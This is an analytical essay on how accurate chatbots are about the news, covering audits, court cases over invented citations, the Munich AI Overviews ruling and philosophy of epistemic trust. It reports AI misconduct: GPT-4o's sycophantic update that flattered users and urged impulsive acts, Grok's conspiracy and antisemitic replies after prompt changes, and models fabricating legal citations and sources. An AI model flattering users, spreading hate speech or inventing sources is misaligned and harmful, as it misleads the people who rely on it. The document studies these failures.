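The 45% figure counts chatbots' news answers with any of several faults, not only inaccuracy. At least 25 of those 45 percentage points are answers with no significant accuracy problem, whose faults were in sourcing, missing context or mixing opinion with fact. A link that doesn't support the answer is a real fault, especially for readers who want to check, but the answer may still be true.

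In an earlier round by the BBC alone, 45 of its journalists judged answers to 100 questions in December 2024. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 51% of the answers had significant issues. The second round added 21 broadcasters and many more languages, so its lower figure of 45% isn't reliable evidence of improvement.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found much higher accuracy in a February 2026 audit. Researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories and put them to six chatbots on the day each story appeared. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. But multiple-choice questions are easier, and when the chatbots had to answer without options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, which would bring the best systems down to about 79%. That is close to the 80% of answers without a significant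 accuracy problem in the EBU and BBC audit, though the two audits used different questions and model versions.

The Stanford team also sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot failed to find a relevant page. In another 32.7%, it answered from a page on the same topic that had different facts. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five regional services. The models read Hindi well, but they did worse because their searches often led to English pages. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every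 Hindi news outlet.

Small mistakes in the question did far more damage. The researchers took some of the questions about the United States and Canada and changed one detail in each, such as who had said something. Four leading chatbots had scored 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Noticing the mistake didn't guarantee a correct answer, as Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but got just 55% of the final answers right. (People fall for false premises too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three of them named a real treaty.)

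Sources on breaking news can also disagree because some are out of date. After Forum AI published its 2026 study of how chatbots handle current events, a journalist asked the chatbots to respond to it. In Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, Gemini gives the example of a search that returns a 9 a.m. article contradicted by an 11 a.m. update. The example is plausible, but a chatbot's explanation of its own errors is itself generated text, so the Stanford team's count of causes is better evidence that the errors come mainly from retrieval.

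Every day for ten weeks, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by Full Fact in October 2026, describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer may be true for most people who ask, but it could lead someone in Scotland to miss a benefit they are entitled to.

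Full Fact had published a harsher assessment in August. It collected chatbots' mistakes about faked images and other false claims, and noted that Grok had once misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as being from Tel Aviv. These examples came from fact-checkers' work on viral falsehoods, where chatbots are most likely to fail, so they can't show how often chatbots fail in general.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

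An error rate means more when there is something to compare it with. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on foreign propaganda, and the chatbots failed less often. The test used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread, with two questions about each. One was neutral, along the lines of "Did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false.

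*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots clearly debunked the false story in about three-quarters of their answers and failed completely in 12 of 180 (7%). Search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%).

The comparison is less decisive than it looks. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. If it accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines failed at the same rate as the chatbots. The standards also differed. A results page passed if a single relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, even if the user had to pick it out from several that did. One caveat near the end could keep a chatbot's answer from being counted as a complete failure. And with only 15 stories, a few unusual ones could change the result.

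The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and the ordinary links, though they still debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google disputed the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links and that such questions are rare.

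A chatbot can debunk a false story more easily if someone has already debunked it. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Chatbots' good results on propaganda therefore depend partly on the work of fact-checkers, and may be worse in the hours before a correction appears.

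### Why the results differ

Many testers choose questions that models are likely to get wrong. Jackson and colleagues removed questions that were easy for leading models, and NPR and NewsGuard asked only about false stories. The resulting error rates are useful for comparing models, but they overstate how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer. The Stanford questions have the opposite bias, since a well-known news organization had just published the answer to each one.

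The same set of answers can produce very different failure rates depending on what counts as a failure. In NPR's test, 7% of the chatbots' answers failed completely, but about 25% fell short of a clear debunking. One answer that fell short without failing completely came from Meta AI, which was asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally. The answer attributed the false story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, so whether it counts as a failure depends on how far people read.

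Tests of citations have the same difficulty. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation. A tester who counts all unsupported claims as errors will report a much higher error rate than one who counts only false claims.

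Accuracy also depends on the version of the model and how long it reasons before answering. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right for 35.3% of the groups at low effort and for 67.6% at its highest setting. People using a free chatbot may not get the setting that a company advertises. Most audits, like the EBU and BBC's, describe products that have since changed.

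When AI products retrieve sources, their test results also reflect legal and commercial differences that have little to do with a model's ability. In the Stanford audit, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 did in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site and has threatened legal action against some that copy its content without permission. A test based on BBC stories therefore puts companies that respect those restrictions at a disadvantage.

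Few audits also grade answers from people. The EBU and BBC did not ask their journalists to apply the same rules to summaries written by colleagues, or to answers that volunteers had found with a search engine. A news service clearly should not have significant accuracy problems in 20% of its answers, but without such a comparison nobody can tell whether a person who relies on a chatbot ends up worse informed than one who skims the headlines.

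### Whether accuracy is improving

Newer models usually do better than older ones on the same questions. In Fan and colleagues' test, the hallucination rate without search fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right for 49.7% of the groups, and Fable 5.2 did so for 73.7%. The top accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% on a later list from Artificial Analysis that used the original questions. It then reached 79% on version 1.1, although changing the questions lowered most models' scores.

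Some of this progress may come from how the testers chose the questions. If they keep questions that 2025 models got wrong, a different model will tend to do better on them even if it knows no more, because some of the old models' failures were bad luck. This effect can't explain the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, since neither was on the panel that Kelly and colleagues used to pick questions. The rise in top accuracy from 39% to 79% is also too large for luck to explain much of it.

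The trend in live products is less clear. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. The models had improved on most tests over that year, but the products had also changed. Axios reported that the chatbots now answered every question, and that their new web searches sometimes led them to unreliable sites, including Russian imitations of established newspapers. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a false claim, so part of the rise probably came from answering more questions.

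The results were better in July 2026, when about a quarter of the answers in NPR and NewsGuard's test did not clearly debunk the false claim. That test used different stories, fewer chatbots and different rules, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the products have improved. It was also conducted only in English. In another audit, NewsGuard found that eight of 11 chatbots were much more likely to repeat falsehoods when asked in Mandarin than in English.

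There is therefore good evidence that newer models know more and make fewer mistakes on fixed questions, but much weaker evidence that chatbots have become more accurate about the news. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year. If it keeps its questions and criteria the same, and updates only the correct answers as policies change, these assessments could be among the first direct measurements of whether live products are getting better.

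## Incidents and court cases

Audits record what a chatbot answered, but rarely who decided how it would answer, who passed on a false answer, or who had to correct it. Journalists, companies and judges investigate these questions after a serious failure. They can often establish how the failure happened, but not how common such failures are, because people mostly investigate failures that are conspicuous or cost somebody money.

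### Two changes to Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, people using Grok on the social network X began getting replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, regardless of what they had asked. One person had posted a picture of a dog, and another had asked how a baseball player was doing. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted.

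xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company concedes that the change got around its review process. xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have staff monitoring Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

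Publishing the prompts helps only if the bias comes from the prompt. In an earlier incident, in February, xAI admitted that a prompt change had kept Grok from naming Elon Musk, the company's owner, and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. It blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers on the subject were still softer in April, when the prompt was supposedly back to normal. The outlet suspects further training or some other hidden control. This is a guess, but outsiders who can read only the prompt cannot rule it out.

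Late on July 7, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok on X, and the update brought back instructions that the company had retired. These instructions caused Grok to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler the next day, sometimes unprompted, and it once called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the replies.

xAI's explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), is unusually specific. The company noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see which one matters. It traced the behavior to three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human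 and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to produce more of it. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

Two of the three lines xAI blamed look harmless, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. A more obvious possible cause is an instruction that xAI did not blame. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Only xAI could run the ablations, so its account of the cause is the only one based on a test.

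### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind came from training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Training on such ratings can turn users' mild preference for agreeable answers into a strong habit in the model. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment testing the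 changes separately, so the ratings are a likely but unproven contributor.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked the new version, but the test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same signal that the new reward was built on, so it was unlikely to reveal sycophancy. Some expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later described as "the wrong call".

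By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good.

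### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had done the research and the other signed the brief without checking it. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases. When the court asked for copies, the two lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and sanctioned them (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

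The main count of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It covers court decisions from around the world in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, usually fake citations. In May 2025 the list had 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025). On October 12, 2026 it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a vendor that downloaded the data.

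The list is therefore about 17 times as long as it was 17 months earlier, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it. More people may be using AI, opponents and judges may be checking more carefully, and courts may be more willing to write about what they find. Charlotin warns that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in filings, and it includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. There is also no count of filings prepared with AI. The 2,184 cases would be about 2% of 100,000 such filings, but about 0.02% of ten million.

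The count also overrepresents invented cases, which are easy to expose because the other side has a motive to look them up and a database to search. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, and this kind of error was much more common than invented references in Fan and colleagues' test of models with web search. Hicks mentions AI-written arguments that hurt the client without being noticed, which may never lead to a court decision about AI.

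Most of the decisions on Charlotin's list involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, but professionals have also cited invented cases. In Britain, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a report saying the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. If so, a lawyer can pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases a week earlier.

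Courts hold the person who files a document responsible for AI-generated errors in it. In September 2026 a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, after finding fictitious citations in three filings (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). The rule is sensible for lawyers, who already have a duty to check what they cite, but it puts no pressure on the company whose product generated the false citations.

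### The Deloitte report

Unlike court filings, reports commissioned by governments often have no opponent checking them. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that applies penalties to people on unemployment benefits. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a real law professor. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

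The department published a corrected version in October, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The new version disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, which the original had not. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the model had produced the errors, but fake works attributed to real scholars are a familiar kind of hallucination.

Neither the consultants who wrote the report nor the officials who accepted it caught the false references, and each group could assume that the other had checked. A reader outside both organizations found them because he knew the field well enough to doubt that a colleague had written one of the cited books. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. Even if that is right, readers of the original could not tell which claims rested on real evidence.

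### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A lawyer or consultant who passes on a false answer can be held accountable for it, but when Google shows a false answer directly to the public, there may be no such intermediary.

In January 2026, a search for the name of a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested adding, produced an AI Overview that began "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions they didn't know they were buying. The Overview had mixed up the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that doesn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

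The publishers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a search still brought up a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On May 28, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

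German courts had long treated search engines as indirect contributors to the harm a web page does, required to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The court held that an AI Overview is instead Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

The court also found that the reasons for limiting search engines' liability don't apply to AI Overviews. The internet would be unusable without search results, but people can manage without summaries of them. A search engine can't investigate every page it lists, but Google can check an Overview against its sources. If Google weren't liable, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the false claims.

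Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a newspaper is liable for a false front page even if the article inside corrects it, and that an Overview likewise reads as a complete answer, with no warning that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google's argument is hard to reconcile with the selling point of an Overview, which is that it saves people the checking.

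PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that Google cited bad customer reviews as evidence, but the customers had complained about service, not subscription traps. The publishers lost on two of their claims because they had not disproved an alleged link to a debt collector and because one statement they objected to did not appear in either Overview. The court did not decide whether Google has to check an Overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained.

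The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the same view and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm decision can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The courts agree less than Vetrugno suggests, however. The Frankfurt court accepted liability in principle but dismissed the claim because the Overview was not false. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims against a search engine, reasoning that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), compares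 the rulings and finds Berlin's approach closer to how AI search works and to European internet law.

In July, a US court refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false AI statements (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The ruling only allows the case to proceed.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

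The Munich court protected two companies' reputations, but most false answers don't damage anyone's reputation. For example, if a chatbot gives someone in Scotland the English rules for a benefit, that person may lose money even though the answer defames no one.

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford proposed a broader remedy for "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident output that contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They argue that although each instance may be trivial, the errors accumulate, gradually degrading what a society knows and making it more uniform.

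They found that European law contains only limited, sector-specific duties of truthfulness. To build a general duty, they draw on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on the 2013 German decision that held Google responsible for its autocomplete suggestions. This duty would require developers to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. The Munich court also discussed the 2013 decision and went further.

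One objection to this duty is that somebody has to decide what is true. A regulator with that power could punish answers the government dislikes. Critics fear the same from the US order on neutral AI. Democratic processes only partly solve this problem, because a majority can be wrong about a fact. The danger is smaller if the duty covers methods, such as checking that a cited page supports the claim, and doesn't involve ruling on disputed claims.

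Developers might also respond by making their chatbots refuse more questions. In discussing the Munich ruling, Grünecker raises a similar worry that liability for every answer would encourage excessive restrictions. Some extra refusals would be welcome, but a person who gets no answer may turn to a worse source. A duty that penalizes only false statements would not account for that risk.

Enforcement would be difficult even if everyone cooperated. A regulator would need a standard for how much error is too much, and testers don't yet agree on what counts as an error. In the United States, the First Amendment would also be an obstacle to the proposal because it protects many false statements. The Munich court gave Google's free-speech interest less weight partly because an algorithm's output doesn't express anyone's conviction, but American judges may not accept that reasoning.

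The argument for a general duty depends most on the claim that small errors add up to serious harm. Court cases are poor evidence for this claim because a court normally requires that a particular statement has injured a particular person or company.

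## Philosophical arguments about reliance and epistemic autonomy

Courts look for a false statement that injured somebody. Philosophers also ask whether people can lose something by relying on true answers, and whether relying on a chatbot differs from relying on a doctor. Their arguments can clarify what it takes to rely on a chatbot well, but they can't establish how many people rely on one badly.

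### Why nobody can work everything out alone

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) opens with examples of beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburetor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

He explains why such beliefs can still be rational with an example of two people, A and B. A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reasons to think that A does. B's reasons are about A, for example that A has spent years studying the subject, and they add nothing to the case for the claim. A chain of people who rely on each other in this way must therefore end with someone who has the evidence.

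Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of the five groups that analyzed the data spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows the result.

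Hardwig calls complete intellectual independence a "romantic ideal" and argues that anyone who pursued it would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson can raise objections, but the expert has to judge whether they are any good. Hardwig makes an exception when the layperson has grounds to doubt the expert's honesty or neutrality, for instance because the expert is protecting a colleague or stands to gain from the answer.

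### Autonomy as choosing whom to trust

On a more modest ideal of autonomy, people judge for themselves which sources deserve trust and then accept what those sources tell them. Hardwig doubts that even this gives them much independence from experts. A patient can spot an obvious quack, but she would generally need a doctor's knowledge to confirm a suspicion that her doctor is incompetent. She can ask other doctors, but then she depends on them too. Still, she has some control over whom she trusts, unlike someone who believes whoever spoke last.

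Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that deferring to an authority can be a way of governing oneself. In her view, an authority's belief is binding on me if I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work out the answer myself. I should then let the authority's view replace my own reasons on the question, rather than just add it to them.

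Arithmetic supports this. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a novice on 60%, independently of each other. In 100 questions they will disagree on about 42, and the expert will be right on 36 of those. If the novice always defers, she is right 90 times. If she follows her own opinion in a random third of the disagreements, she gains 2 right answers and loses 12, so her score falls to 80. Overruling the expert helps only if she can pick out the cases where the expert is wrong.

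Arnon Keren, a critic of Zagzebski, points out that a novice who disagrees with an expert can also suspend judgment, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replies that a good authority can suspend judgment too, and will sometimes advise the novice to do so. A chatbot that never suspends judgment can't give this advice.

Zagzebski accepts that an object, such as a satellite navigation system, can have authority of this kind. She adds that authority in its fullest sense involves trust between two people, one of whom intentionally helps the other live by standards she accepts. So her theory permits a user to defer to a chatbot, provided the user has judged conscientiously that it is more likely to be right than she is, but the theory doesn't explain how she could make that judgment.

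### Goldman's tests applied to a chatbot

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide in practice which of two rival experts to believe, and considers five kinds of evidence she might use. Suppose a patient's doctor recommends a drug to lower her cholesterol, but a chatbot's answer is that she doesn't need it.

She could start with the arguments on each side. She may be unable to judge the medical premises, but she can notice whether one side answers the other's objections. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may reflect practice in debating more than knowledge. This warning fully applies to a chatbot, which can produce a fluent rebuttal to almost anything, including a correct diagnosis. She can check this by asking it to argue for the drug. If the second case is as persuasive as the first, persuasiveness is little help in deciding which is right.

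Goldman's next kind of evidence is agreement from other experts, and its value depends on whether they reached their views independently. Suppose she starts with even odds, and each expert is right 80% of the time. One expert's "yes" raises the odds to 4 to 1. An independent "yes" from a second expert raises them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second expert just repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second expert copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%.

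In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that only independent opinions can add weight. For example, if a student compared several teachers before choosing one, her choice gives outsiders some reason to trust that teacher. Chatbots aren't like that student, and two of them may agree because their developers trained them on much of the same text. Asking the same chatbot again helps even less if it gets the same questions wrong each time, as GPT-6.2 Astra largely did in the test of easy questions.

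The patient could also check how others have assessed her doctor and the chatbot. Her doctor has a degree and a license. The chatbot's nearest equivalents are benchmark scores and audits, which are more precise than a license but cover less. A person who passes a medical exam has usually also learned to notice when a case is unusual, whereas the models that Alber and colleagues trained on medical misinformation did as well on standard medical tests as models trained without it. The benchmark scores and audits may also describe a version of the chatbot that the company has since replaced.

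Next, she should consider interests and biases. A doctor might earn money from a prescription, and the company behind a chatbot has commercial interests. Training on ratings can also tilt a chatbot's answers toward what the user seems to want, so if she mentioned that she hates taking pills, that may explain the answer. She can test this more easily with a chatbot than with a doctor by starting a new conversation, saying that she would feel safer on the drug, and seeing whether the advice changes.

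Goldman's last kind of evidence is an expert's track record. A novice can't follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but she can see whether it happens. Researchers have graded thousands of chatbot answers, and few patients could find a comparable record for their doctor. But the record is hard to apply to a particular question. In the Stanford audit, for example, GPT-5 did well on ordinary news questions but badly on those containing a small mistake. A patient who misremembers her test result won't realize that her question contains one.

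Goldman's tests have always been hard to pass. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that philosophers should give up on the problem, because attempts to solve it won't reliably take a novice from doubt to a better justified judgment. Hardwig also concedes that when experts disagree, a layperson has to suspend judgment or choose on grounds that aren't rational. In this example, it is probably sensible to take the chatbot's argument back to the doctor, who can assess it and is accountable for the prescription.

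### Why ordinary ways of judging a source fail

Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no rival expert to compare it with. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus examines five methods people use to decide whether to believe a claim they find online, and argues that chatbots undermine all of them.

One way to judge a source is to ask whether it is an authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people talk but not of the world they talk about. He imagines training a language model on chess games and everything people have written about chess. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of a move.

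Magnus discusses a finding that is awkward for his view: a small model trained only on records of Othello games developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that in a chatbot, such a representation would be just one part of a model of all discourse, so text about Shakespeare's *Othello* could interfere with it. This is a reason to expect errors, but only testing can show how frequent they are.

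Style is normally a useful clue to expertise, since people who can write like physicists have usually learned some physics. Language models break this link because developers train them to produce text that resembles experts' writing. This is probably Magnus's strongest point, and it gets stronger as models improve, because errors become rarer but the remaining ones sound no less expert.

Readers can also ask whether the content is plausible. This works for rejecting absurd claims but less well for accepting reasonable ones, because human writers usually show whether they are reporting or guessing, and Magnus argues that chatbots cannot. That claim is too strong for current systems, since some abstain on most questions they would otherwise get wrong, but many still state guesses as facts.

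Another method is to test a source on things one already knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, though not in the usual sense. This makes sense with a human source because it would be a strange coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could answer well about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science, and then badly about a related thesis that appears in only a handful of papers.

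The work on singleton rates suggests why this happens. The facts a reader already knows are often widely known, and she is more likely to need help with obscure facts, on which a chatbot is least reliable. So it is not so strange for a chatbot to be more accurate on facts she can check than on those she can't, and a spot check on familiar material will tend to overstate its reliability.

Finally, a reader can compare several sources. Magnus objects that several chatbots are hardly better than one, and that anyone who will consult traditional sources anyway doesn't need a chatbot. His objection is dated, because the tests he describes used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and many current chatbots search the web and link to what they find. A reader might therefore use one to locate the traditional sources. She would still have to open them, since Fan and colleagues found that even when chatbots used search,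 the pages they cited often failed to support their claims.

Magnus concludes that people shouldn't trust chatbots without a reason they can explain, and that the familiar reasons for trust don't apply to chatbots. He doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy.

### The case against reliance

Other critics argue that something is wrong with relying on chatbots even when the answers are good. No one of them defends every step, but together their arguments run roughly as follows:

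1. A belief that I take from a source is justified only if someone along the chain has evaluated the evidence and I have good reason to think so.
2. A chatbot doesn't evaluate evidence. It produces likely text, without any concern for whether the text is true.
3. Its fluent answers make users feel that the evaluating has been done, so they neither do it themselves nor look for someone who has.
4. People who stop evaluating evidence gradually lose the habit and the ability, and chatbots depend on such people for the knowledge they pass on.
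5. Relying on chatbots therefore leaves people with less justified beliefs, even when the answers are true, and in time leaves everyone with less reliable knowledge.

The claim that chatbots are indifferent to truth comes from *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024). The paper uses "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is, from liars, who pay attention to it in order to hide it. *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* (Humphries) defines soft bullshit as anything produced without regard for the truth, and hard bullshit as also involving an attempt to deceive people about the speaker's aims. Chatbots' output can therefore be called soft bullshit without taking a view on whether chatbots have intentions.

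Hicks and colleagues prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination" partly because metaphors shape how policymakers and the public understand a technology. "Hallucination" suggests an occasional malfunction in a system that otherwise perceives the world. On their account, the same process produces both true and false answers, with the same indifference to truth.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) use "epistemia" to mean a condition in which fluent, plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they have an answer without having judged it. They insist that this doesn't depend on the error rate. An accurate chatbot can produce epistemia as well as an inaccurate one, and perhaps more easily, since users have fewer occasions to become suspicious.

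Part of their argument rests on the doubtful claims that language models lack any internal measure of uncertainty and must always produce an output. A model does always produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know". GPT-4's good calibration after pretraining is also hard to reconcile with the lack of any internal measure of uncertainty. Their point about users still holds, because people can skip the work of judging regardless of what happens inside the model.

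*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) comes closest to the claim about lost abilities. It distinguishes beliefs that merely come from a reliable process from those held with reflective justification, meaning that the person has access to good reasons for them. For example, reading in a textbook that infinite sets come in different sizes gives someone a reliable belief, and understanding the proof gives them reflective justification.

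Hila agrees with Hardwig that people must take most of their beliefs on trust. A commuter can reasonably cross a bridge without checking the engineering, but only because engineers have checked it. Hila therefore argues that everyone has a duty to apply the highest standards in their own field and to keep evaluating the sources they use outside it. If engineers start taking answers from chatbots without understanding them, the commuter no longer has good reason to trust the bridge, and over time fewer people produce well-reasoned work for chatbots to draw on.

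The argument is therefore much stronger against some uses than others. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, similarly defends thinking for oneself as an ideal for people acting as experts, without demanding it of everyone. The lawyers who filed invented cases and the consultants who cited invented books failed in this role, whereas a tourist who asks a chatbot when a museum opens has no duty to work out the answer independently.

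Hila also describes a way the decline might stop. If the supply of reliable knowledge stagnated, people would have new incentives to reason for themselves. Philosophical argument cannot settle whether those incentives would arrive before people lost the skills to do so.

### Whether reliability is enough

One reply is that nobody needs to have evaluated the evidence. According to reliabilism, which Goldman himself did much to develop, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it has no concern for the truth. Marchal and colleagues apply this view to AI, arguing that a system can give justified outputs without understanding or intentions, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

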